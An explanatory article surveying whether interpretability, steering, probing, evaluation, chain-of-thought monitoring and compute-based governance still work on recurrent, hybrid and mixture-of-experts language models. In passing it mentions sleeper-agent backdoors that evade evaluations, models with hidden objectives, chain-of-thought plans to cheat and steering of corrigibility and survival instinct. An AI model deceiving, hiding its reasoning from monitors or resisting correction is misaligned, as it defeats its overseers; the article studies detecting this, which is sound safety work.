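# Would a change in AI hardware or architecture break today's safety tools?

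## What today's safety tools assume about models and chips

AI safety tools are the methods that developers, outside auditors and governments use to inspect and test AI systems and to track who can build them. Most were developed when almost every leading language model was a transformer and ran on digital chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). They therefore rely on assumptions that nobody needed to state at the time. For example, interpretability researchers expect to find an informative vector at a certain place in the network, and regulators expect training to end, so that someone can then add up the arithmetic operations it used. Some existing designs break one or the other of these assumptions, including recurrent models, models that refine a whole passage at once, and looped transformers, which run their internal vectors through the same layers several times before producing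 a token.

### From prompt to token

Software first splits a prompt such as "The keys to the old cabinet" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that the model learned during training. The entry for a token is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. This list is a vector called the token's embedding. From then on, the model works only with vectors like this, one for each position in the text.

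The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and neither block overwrites what it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the arithmetic of one layer in two steps, with h for the incoming vectors:

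h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Apply this layer after layer, and the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of every update so far. Researchers call that running total the residual stream. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier position. It divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights,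 and a fourth matrix converts the average into an update for the residual stream. In the example, some head may put most of its weight on "keys" when it updates the last position, and so carry over the information that the subject is plural.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it much wider, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original width. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while MLPs transform it and supply stored facts.

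After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here, "are" might get a high probability and "is" a low one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so the model can use all of them when it processes each new token.

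Nearly all of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel. It works on digital numbers, usually of 16 bits or fewer, which has consequences that people working on safety rarely have to think about. An engineer can copy the model's weights (the matrix entries set by training) to another chip without any loss. Software can stop at any layer and save the numbers there. Anyone who knows the model's dimensions can calculate how many operations a token requires before the machine is switched on.

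### What the tools need

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Their simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from activations, such as whether a statement is true. Networks seem to store more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite each activation vector as a few active features that a person can label.

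Steering vectors change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down as soon as the patient objects. To correct this, the developer writes pairs of inputs, one holding firm and one giving in, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at the last token in one chosen layer. The average difference between the two recordings is the steering vector, which the developer adds back at the same layer at every step of generation. Nearly every element of this method is part of a transformer or of how transformers generate text. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, so that adding the direction adds the concept. The survey treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

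Interpretability tools need to read activations at a point in the model where those activations carry meaning. Black-box evaluation needs much less access. The tester only sends inputs and collects outputs, whether the subject is bioweapons knowledge or willingness to deceive. Evaluators do need fixed weights, because a result applies only to the weights they tested. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In the sleeper-agent experiments, researchers planted deceptive behaviour that standard evaluations missed, and other researchers later detected it from the model's activations. That result is much of the reason it matters whether interpretability still works after a change of architecture.

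Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A person or a second model can monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a coding task. This works only if the text is in a language people can read and contains the reasoning that matters. CoT monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what drives the model's behaviour. A model that did most of its thinking in its internal vectors could have low monitorability even if it wrote fluent English.

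Governments mostly work from outside the model. Chip-level governance borrows from the control of fissile material and involves locating high-end chips, monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and stopping smuggling. Some proposals add a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature on or near the chip that reports or restricts where or how the chip is used, for example by reporting its location. All of these measures require officials to specify which chips are covered and then find them, which is feasible while frontier AI runs on a few recognisable product lines from a few makers.

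Compute thresholds are cruder and easier to administer. A law sets a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer whose training run exceeds it has extra duties, such as testing or reporting. The law uses training compute as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. This works only if someone can count the operations and the training run has a beginning and an end.

None of these tools works perfectly on transformers either. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on inputs that differ from the examples used to create them. They also cite a comparison in which automated auditors predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading activations than with plain transcripts. A fair test of any tool on a new architecture should therefore use its performance on transformers as the baseline, so that existing weaknesses are not blamed on the new design.

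### Design, training and hardware

People use "a new paradigm" for changes as different as new chips and new model architectures, and which safety tools are at risk depends largely on where the change occurs.

A developer can change a model's design in software, using the GPUs they already own. For example, they can replace attention with a recurrent state that compresses the past, or send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Export officials would not notice the change, but interpretability researchers may find that the vector that used to hold the relevant information now holds only some of it.

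A developer can also keep the architecture and change how the model learns, for example by updating an ordinary transformer's weights slightly after each day's work. A probe can still read the residual stream, though the directions in it may slowly drift. Evaluation is harder, because the model in use in June is no longer the one that passed in March. Regulators who count training compute no longer have a date on which to stop counting.

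If a company moved a trained model to chips that compute with electric currents or brief spikes, the rules that describe chips and operations would probably be the first to fail. The change of hardware alone would not stop the model from writing a chain of thought.

In practice, changes in hardware and algorithms influence each other. GPUs run designs made of large matrix multiplications efficiently, which is part of why transformers did so well, and researchers had to restructure older algorithms into big batches before GPUs helped much. A chip with different strengths would suit different designs. The distinction between hardware and algorithms still matters, because a claim like "new hardware will make interpretability obsolete" needs an argument that the new hardware will lead to a new algorithm.

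The usual way to show that step comes from David Marr (1945–1980), a British cognitive scientist who studied vision. Marr held that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels, and illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds by a particular method, such as base ten with carrying, though binary would also work. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or, in a modern register, a circuit. Someone can replace the gears with a circuit and keep the same method, in which case a manual that explains the carrying is still correct.

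For a language model, the computational level is predicting the next token, the algorithmic level is the transformer, and the implementation is the GPU. Interpretability tools work almost entirely at the algorithmic level, and in ordinary practice they can ignore the hardware. Google trained its open-weight Gemma models on its own chips, called TPUs, and researchers elsewhere study them on Nvidia GPUs with the standard tools. The activations agree apart from small rounding differences. Chip governance applies at the level of implementation. Compute thresholds depend on both the algorithm and the implementation, because the algorithm determines the number of operations, but only digital hardware performs them in a form that can be counted.

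Marr's levels are not always separate, though. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. The winning design depended on components that were not connected to the path from input to output. It relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts of the chip, so a logic diagram would have left out something essential. Quantum computers are a clearer example, because a classical algorithm does not simply run on one, and someone has to devise a new algorithm that uses interference. Marr's scheme shows that a hardware change *need* not alter the algorithm, but whether a particular change does is an engineering question.

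### Fixed structure or direct transfer

Matt Farr and colleagues at Groundless, a research group, think the field relies too heavily on AI architectures and hardware staying the same. Their paper, *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), began as a poster at a Tokyo AI safety conference in 2025, and ILIAD, a venue for alignment research, accepted a longer version. They use "substrate" to cover both of Marr's lower levels, the algorithm and the machine, or, informally, whatever layer a researcher can usually ignore. A weight is only a number until it is part of an architecture, and the architecture in turn relies on software and chips that everyone takes for granted.

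They argue that this kind of safety work rests on two assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough, as capabilities grow, for today's techniques to remain relevant. The second is that knowing this structure lets researchers make reliable statements about safety. Their main example is mechanistic interpretability because it shows these assumptions most clearly, but they suspect that much other alignment work shares them.

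They then describe ways the structure could change, the mildest of which needs no new model. Researchers might have good probes for a model's goals and plans, but a company could then place the model inside an agent system with external memory and tools. The plan may now sit partly in a notes file, which the probes don't cover. In the more extreme cases, people invent a new architecture, then AI systems help invent architectures that people barely understand, and finally systems modify themselves. In their view, commercial pressure makes all this worse, because a developer who insists on a design people can understand may lose to one who does not.

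The best evidence in Groundless is historical. Interpretability research on recurrent networks relied on text being processed in sequence, and much of that work lost value when transformers arrived, with attention reaching across positions. The disruption was milder with Mamba, a recurrent design whose computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but researchers still had to rework the transformer tools before they could use them. Groundless grants that the shifts so far have been minor and that the reworking has gone fairly well. It argues that carrying an insight from one substrate to another takes skilled labour each time, with no general formula.

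Some researchers already recognise this problem. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems in interpretability. They say that the field developed its methods on transformer-based language models, and that some of these methods have carried over to other designs with varying success. They also point out that the study of circuits, the sub-networks responsible for a particular behaviour, began in convolutional image networks, which have no attention. Interpretability has therefore already carried over from one architecture to another, from convolutional networks to transformers.

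Tim Hua is much more hopeful in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment. For the sake of argument, he accepts the pessimist's premise that the first AI capable of taking over will be quite different from today's large language models (LLMs). He thinks alignment research on LLMs would still lower the risk, and says he was surprised by how much of it might transfer directly.

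Hua's case is strongest for black-box evaluations. Tests for dangerous capabilities or scheming, and the software that runs them, need only inputs and outputs, so they should work on a non-LLM system without modification. Many experiments should also be repeatable. Researchers often train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, and then test whether auditors can find it. They could do this with any system they can train. Hua also expects sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to carry over, because a general AI will not need all its knowledge for any one task. Only a few components should be active at a time, which would make them easier to follow than thousands. He is more careful about steering, and says he has no principled reason to expect it to transfer. The clearest exception is research on chain of thought, which requires a system that produces visible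 reasoning.

Making LLMs safer could also help indirectly. Even if LLMs are not the final danger, developers will probably use them to build and oversee whatever comes next, and a trustworthy LLM would be a better overseer than an untrustworthy one. Hua concedes that better-aligned LLMs might also speed up the building of their successors.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different changes. Hua defines an LLM as a model trained with gradient descent, first on a large amount of data and then through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. By that definition, a Mamba model trained in the usual way is still an LLM, whatever chip it runs on. The non-LLM systems in the post are more unusual, and include AIs that gain most of their abilities by updating a memory bank, or that learn to act before they learn much about the world. Hua also assumes that these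 systems are at most moderately stronger than current models and that people can train them to do specific things. The self-modifying systems Groundless worries about might not meet either condition.

Hua's main caveat is that other systems may generalise differently. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might not predict the behaviour of another kind of AI, and a flaw that researchers train into such a system might look nothing like one that arises by itself. This weakens the part of the argument that looked safest, because an evaluation that runs without modification can stop measuring what it used to measure and still return scores with no error message. A broken probe is easier to notice, since it is likely to perform badly on examples whose answers the researcher already knows.

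Much then depends on whether different systems trained on the same world represent it in similar ways. Hua relies on this idea several times, both for translating a new system's internals into familiar concepts and for hoping that behaviour will generalise similarly. The evidence in the survey by Barez and colleagues is mixed. Similar algorithms and patterns do recur across models, tasks and scales. There is less support for the stronger claim that the internal representations themselves converge, and recent studies have found the similarity measures behind it to be fragile. If only the weaker claim holds, researchers moving to a new design would know roughly what to look for but would have to find it again each time.

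How bad that would be depends on who does the finding. Hua expects coding assistants to do most of the work of repeating old experiments on new systems, which would make the skilled labour, a concern raised in Groundless, fairly cheap. But the same assistants can also help invent new architectures, perhaps faster than anyone ports the tools. And if a company keeps its architecture secret and offers only a text interface, outside researchers can't port the tools to it.

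## Interpretability methods tested on recurrent models

The most direct way to check whether interpretability tools depend on the transformer is to test them on recurrent language models. Two recurrent families, Mamba and RWKV, performed as well as transformers of similar size without attention layers, and researchers soon tried the existing tools on them. The results also matter for models already in use, since several recent families combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers.

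### A memory that does not grow

A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent model instead carries a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, and updates it at every token. (This recurrence runs along the text, whereas a looped transformer repeats its layers on the same token.)

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent design whose mathematics comes from control engineering. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write the core of a Mamba layer as two equations. With s for the state, they are:

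s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t, and y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, y_t is the output, and the state starts at zero. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t how strongly the new token affects the state, and C_t what the layer reads out. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba computes them from each input, so it can retain information from some tokens and ignore others.

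One learned quantity, the step size Δ, controls both how much of its old state a layer keeps and how strongly it writes in the new token. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) shows that A_t, which multiplies the old state, equals exp(Δ_t A), and that B_t, which scales the new input, is proportional to Δ_t. Suppose A is −1 for one number in the state. If Δ is 0.1, the layer keeps about 90% of that number and adds little of the new token. If Δ is 3, it keeps about 5% and adds the new token thirty times as strongly as before.

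A Mamba layer surrounds this recurrence with a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, and a gate, which multiplies the output by numbers computed from the current token. This block replaces both attention and the MLP. The layer adds its result to the vector it received, as a transformer layer does, so Mamba also has a residual stream.

RWKV has a residual stream too. Its layers alternate between "time mixing", which moves information along the text, and "channel mixing", which does roughly the job of an MLP. Time mixing is a form of linear attention, which has no softmax, so the model can add each token's key and value to a running total instead of storing them separately. This total is a vector in RWKV version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5.

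Neither design computes an attention map, the table of weights between tokens that researchers can read in a transformer. In a transformer, they can look up how much weight the last position put on "keys" and how much on "cabinet". Mamba stores the contributions of both words in the same numbers.

### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test. They took three methods with published results on transformers and repeated the experiments on Mamba and RWKV, changing as little as possible.

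"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" first tests steering vectors on Mamba 2.8b and RWKV-v5 7b, both fine-tuned to chat. It compares them with two transformers, Llama-2-7b-chat and BTLM-3b, the second of which had the same pretraining data as the Mamba model. The multiple-choice test questions covered seven behaviours, including corrigibility, survival instinct, hallucination and sycophancy. In one question, the developers say they would like the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. The steering vectors were built in the standard way, from the residual stream at the answer letter, and multiplied by a number between −3 and 3 before being added back.

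Steering worked on the recurrent models, but somewhat more weakly than on transformers. The largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15, in the probability of an answer showing survival instinct. The largest in BTLM, a transformer, was about 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama on some behaviours, though more consistently from layer to layer. These figures are best cases, because Paulo and colleagues report whichever layer gave the largest effect. The tests also measure a choice between two letters, which is quite different from a long conversation. The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is too small to rank the architectures, but the results do show that steering worked in models without attention.

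Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all their memory of earlier text passes through one compact state. They therefore computed a second kind of steering vector from the state. Adding it also changed behaviour, but using both vectors worked only slightly better than using one, perhaps because steering the residual stream already alters the state. Steering the state does have a practical advantage. Researchers normally add a steering vector at every token the model generates, but the effect of a single addition to the state can persist. For example, RWKV wrote a requested story about dogs in French after a "use French" vector was added to its state once, just before the reply.

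The tuned lens is a way of reading a model's provisional guess about the next token from a middle layer. It works because the final output depends on a sum:

output scores = Norm(h + all later updates) × W

Here h is the residual stream at a given layer, Norm is the rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores. The simpler logit lens leaves out the updates from later layers. The tuned lens first applies a small linear correction to h, trained separately for each layer to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

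The method needs layers that add their updates to a running total, with the rescaling before each block. The formula doesn't involve attention, so it doesn't matter how a layer computes its update. Residual blocks of this general kind predate transformers, and earlier work had already read predictions from the middle of image classifiers built with them. Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. In each model, the lenses' predictions improved steadily with depth and beat the logit lens's at every layer, as in transformers.

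One difference was that in Mamba's early layers, both lenses returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess about the next one. This happened because these Mamba models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. A transformer can share its matrices in the same way, so recurrence isn't the cause, but someone unaware of this could mistake the difference for a fact about how Mamba processes text.

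The remaining experiment most closely resembles a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes only on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A successful probe would recover the right answer from the activations even though the model gave the wrong one.

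Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six kinds of probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba, and most scored slightly lower on BTLM. A detector meant to flag the Bob cases as unusual scored a little lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

The averages don't show how much results varied between subjects. On Mamba, probes averaged 0.92 for the sentiment of a text but only 0.50 for modular addition and for squaring. The transformer's probes failed on the same two tasks. The modular addition probes probably had little to detect, since Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard Alice questions, where it was supposed to be right. But Mamba scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probes missed information the model had. An auditor would have to account for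 this problem with either architecture.

All these probes read the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues did not try to extract the truth from the recurrent state, but suggested it as future work. They also left out circuit analysis, which depends much more than probing does on the parts inside a layer.

### Attention maps rebuilt from the recurrence

Mamba doesn't compute an attention map, but researchers can derive one. Write out the recurrence for three tokens, substituting each state into the next:

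y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

The factor in front of x_1 is the weight of the first token in the third output. In general, token j contributes to output i with weight C_i (A_i … A_{j+1}) B_j. Ali and colleagues arrange these weights in a table, which they call hidden attention. As in an ordinary attention map for a language model, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

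Mamba produces far more of these tables than a transformer does. Each channel of a Mamba layer produces one for every number in its part of the state. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads per layer, and Ali and colleagues put the overall difference at about a factor of 1,000. Nobody can inspect that many tables by eye, and the explanation methods average them, which discards the differences between channels. Mamba's weights also don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and need not add up to one.

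Ali and colleagues then had to rebuild the explanation methods that use attention maps. One of these, attention rollout, multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace influence back to the input. For Mamba, they averaged the hidden maps over all channels and added a term for the residual connection. A more elaborate method, which also uses gradients to show what contributed to a particular answer, needed further changes to account for Mamba's gate.

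Ali and colleagues tested the explanations on image classifiers, mainly by checking whether the highlighted pixels covered the object in the picture. With rollout, the Mamba explanations labelled 71% of pixels correctly, compared with 67% for the transformer. With the gradient-based method, Mamba scored 75% and the transformer 79%. Ali and colleagues point out that scores from different models don't show which model is easier to explain. Still, the maps rebuilt for Mamba were about as useful as the transformer's.

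Rezaei Jafari and colleagues doubt that attention maps are a good basis for explanations in any architecture, because a high attention weight does not guarantee that a token mattered to the answer. They adapted a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. The shares should add up to the original score. In Mamba, the standard procedure broke this rule in three places: an activation function, the recurrence with its changing settings, and the gate. The error was plainest at the gate, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the procedure counted the input's contribution twice.

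The fix was to treat certain quantities as constants while passing the shares backwards, which takes only a few lines of code. Without it, the old procedure still ran on Mamba and produced a plausible heat map with the wrong numbers. Because the procedure didn't crash, somebody had to notice the error before it could be fixed.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used the hidden maps to look for places where Mamba squeezes too much information through too few channels. The twentieth layer of Mamba-130M appeared to be one, so they multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5 while the model ran. They applied the same procedure to other state-space models. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, with no tuning for any particular benchmark.

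This is good evidence that people can intervene usefully in a recurrent model's internals, but weaker evidence that they understand those internals. The selection procedure chose 668 of 768 candidate components in Mamba-130M, which is most of the layer and a large share to call a bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues were also trying to make the models more accurate, so their result has no direct bearing on whether someone could steer a large recurrent model away from deception or towards accepting correction.

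### Facts and circuits

Circuit research tries to identify the components that cause a behaviour. Its basic tool, activation patching, copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan played professionally, which the model should complete with "basketball". Replacing his name with Pelé changes the answer to "soccer". The researchers then repeat the Pelé run, restoring one internal vector from the Jordan run. If "basketball" comes back, that vector carried the relevant information. Each vector's score is the share of the lost probability that it restores.

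Sharma and colleagues did this for 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Both models showed strong effects at the last word of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Researchers associate a transformer's MLPs with stored facts because the MLPs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. The team found no Mamba component that specialised in this way.

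ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, also worked on Mamba. It makes a small, calculated change to one matrix, for example so that the model names England as the country Emmanuel Macron leads. ROME normally changes a matrix in an MLP, which Mamba doesn't have, so Sharma and colleagues tried three of Mamba's own matrices on 2,000 invented facts. Edits to each of the three worked well over a range of early to middle layers.

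Methods that cut the connection between two particular tokens were harder to apply to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can set one attention weight to zero without changing the others. In Mamba, a convolution blends neighbouring tokens and a nonlinear function is applied to the blend before the recurrence starts, so no single number represents only one token's contribution to another. Hidden attention, which describes the recurrence as tables of token-to-token weights, does not remove this problem because it leaves out the convolution.

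Soon afterwards, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, partly worked out the circuit a Mamba model uses for a task familiar from transformer research. Given a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink, the model has to work out that Mary receives it. They used Mamba-370m, the smallest version that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. They also adapted an automatic circuit-finding tool that takes account of token positions. They call their results initial evidence that circuit methods work on Mamba, which seems right for one task in a model of that size.

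### Similar performance, different mechanisms

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) gives a reason not to assume that architectures do the same things internally just because old experiments can be repeated on them. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as a few countries paired with their capitals. It compares transformers, Mamba, its successor Mamba2 and two hybrid models, all with around a billion parameters.

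In some transformers, certain attention heads produce a function vector, an output that represents the task. To find these heads, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then added that average to the same head while the model handled a prompt with no examples. If the model did the task better, the head carried some of the information examples would have provided.

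Extracting a task vector from selected heads and reusing it worked in transformers and in the original Mamba when the task was to recall a fact. It had little effect in Mamba2, although removing the selected heads hurt Mamba2 about as much as it hurt the other models. Mamba2 evidently uses those heads, but apparently not to hold a task vector that can be extracted. Wang and colleagues guess that the heads are too small to hold one. In the two hybrids, most of the useful heads were in the attention layers, and steering the recurrent parts made answers worse on tasks that required understanding a passage.

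Mamba and Mamba2 have closely related equations, but a method that worked on one largely failed on the other. The models' behaviour gave only faint hints of this difference. Their learning curves were broadly similar, although Mamba2 and one hybrid gained little from correct examples on the passage tasks. The models' training data also differed, and the study could not control for this, so architecture may not explain everything. Safety tools that work on one recurrent model may still fail on its next version.

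Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison of what different models represent. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026) used them on the middle layers of Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia.

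This is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that different architectures learn the same concepts, on which Hua's hopes for transfer partly depend. Nagaraj and colleagues called features "aligned" if their overlap exceeded 0.35, and the best match reached only 0.41. Even in that pair, more than half of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one. They chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores, and they had no baseline from random pairs. Chance can produce overlaps of this size if features are active often enough. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would have an expected overlap of 0.35. A well-trained sparse autoencoder should have few such features, but only a baseline could rule out chance.

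The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features in the autoencoder for Mamba and 32,768 in the one for Pythia, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches. In the study's most interesting observation, one Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and stray capitals in Spanish, while its Pythia match responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces unrelated details together, but a dictionary less than half the size could do the same in any architecture. The 99.98% figure is therefore unreliable, though the general conclusion may well be right, since they also cite a comparison of Mamba and Pythia that measured correlation and found broad similarity.

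### Hybrid models

A fixed-size state is a poor place to keep exact details. Purely recurrent models have trouble copying text and finding one item in a long list, and developers have largely dealt with this by putting some attention back. The hybrid models released by 2026 include Jamba, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H and Falcon-H1. Recurrent layers usually outnumber attention layers by a wide margin:

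| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 37 | 6 | 86% |

Falcon-H1 doesn't fit the table because it runs attention and recurrence side by side within each layer.

Attention layers and recurrent layers seem to do different jobs in hybrid models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, deleted either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item when they had only the keys and values, but accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state.

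The pattern reversed for the style of the answer. When the context told the model to answer only in a certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the model's success at following the instruction, while the keys and values alone preserved about 1%. The state also carried most of the effect of a persona described in the context. In one example, a model that had kept only its keys and values could name French as the required language but replied to a greeting in English.

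Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, so some of these failures might be side effects of the deletion. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the intact keys and values from one context with the intact recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested by the second. Damage would not easily explain this result, which agrees with the earlier experiment in which a single change to RWKV's state made it write in French.

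The finding matters for safety because monitoring often concerns how a model is disposed to act. If a persona affects behavior mainly through the recurrent state, a researcher who looks only at attention could confirm that the model can access an instruction and still not know whether the model will follow it. A probe on the residual stream might pick up the disposition, since recurrent layers write their output there, but Afendulev and colleagues leave training probes to future work.

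Recurrent layers also help with exact recall. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. An attention layer looks up the answer, but the group of recurrent layers just before it supplies most of the query, the vector that determines which entry the attention layer selects. When they copied that group's output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B answered the wrong question in 97% to 99% of cases. This fits the earlier result of zero, because Afendulev and colleagues deleted only what the state had kept from the context, so the recurrent layers still processed the question and could build a query from it.

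Activation patching therefore works on hybrids, but researchers have to choose which layers to patch together. In the Qwen models tested this way, changing any single recurrent layer in the group did nothing, while changing all three together redirected the answer. Removing the group from Qwen3.5-9B could, on its own, have made the group look unimportant, because later layers compensated and the model still answered more than 90% of questions correctly. In Qwen3.5-27B and 35B-A3B, changing a single group could not redirect the answer, so the researchers had to change several at once.

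Zeng and colleagues also provide better evidence of shared mechanisms than the overlap between autoencoder features. They replaced the query-building layers of a Granite model with those of a Qwen model, using only a fitted linear map at each end to translate between the models' vectors. The companies had trained these models separately, with different recurrent equations. Accuracy recovered from nearly zero to 92% in the smaller pair of models and 94% in the larger, while simple substitutes reached at most 28%. The reverse swap worked equally well in the small models but recovered little accuracy in the large ones, where Granite splits query-building between two groups of layers.

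Barez and colleagues are less pessimistic about recurrent models than about diffusion language models, to which they say many techniques do not directly apply. For recurrent models, they mostly list open questions: how the state stores and updates information, whether it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and how to trace a cause through successive updates. The hybrid experiments have begun to answer the last question for one simple task. Another approach is to design the state to be readable from the start. *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) does this by making each number in the state a coefficient in a polynomial that approximates the past input. Its models handle synthetic problems, but it is unclear whether a language model built this way could compete.

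The largest hybrids in these experiments, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, were tested only on finding a word in a list of eight pairs. The tests closest to safety, which involved steering corrigibility and trying to recover the true answer when a model gave a false one, used recurrent models of at most 7 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues excluded hybrids because a model with attention did not meet their definition of a recurrent network. Nobody seems to have repeated the Alice and Bob experiment on a hybrid the size of Qwen3.5-27B, with one set of probes on the residual stream and another on the recurrent state. Qwen3.5-27B's weights are public, so an outside group could run this experiment.

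## Mixture-of-experts models: sparsity that is already in use

Unlike recurrent designs, which replace attention, mixture-of-experts models keep it and change the other block in each layer, the MLP. Instead of one large MLP, each layer has many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a model store a lot while doing little arithmetic per token, and it has become the usual way to build large language models. Interpretability researchers have had to adapt to the design while the models were already in use, so it is a good test of how quickly safety tools catch up.

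### How routing works

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a typical mixture-of-experts model. It has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token (hence "A4B"). Each of its 30 layers has 128 routed experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

When a token's vector x reaches this block, the router multiplies it by a small learned matrix to get 128 scores, one for each routed expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The router keeps the eight experts with the largest weights, and the other 120 do no work on this token. Each selected expert processes x separately, and the layer adds up the results:

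y = g_1 E_1(x) + … + g_8 E_8(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of the i-th selected expert and g_i is its weight. The layer adds y and the shared expert's output to the residual stream. Models differ in details, such as whether the softmax comes before or after the selection.

Each routed expert in this model has only about 6 million parameters, but the 3,840 experts together hold roughly 23 billion of the model's 26 billion. Each token passes through 240 of these experts. Training operations scale with the active parameters, so the model counts as much smaller under a law based on operations than its total size suggests.

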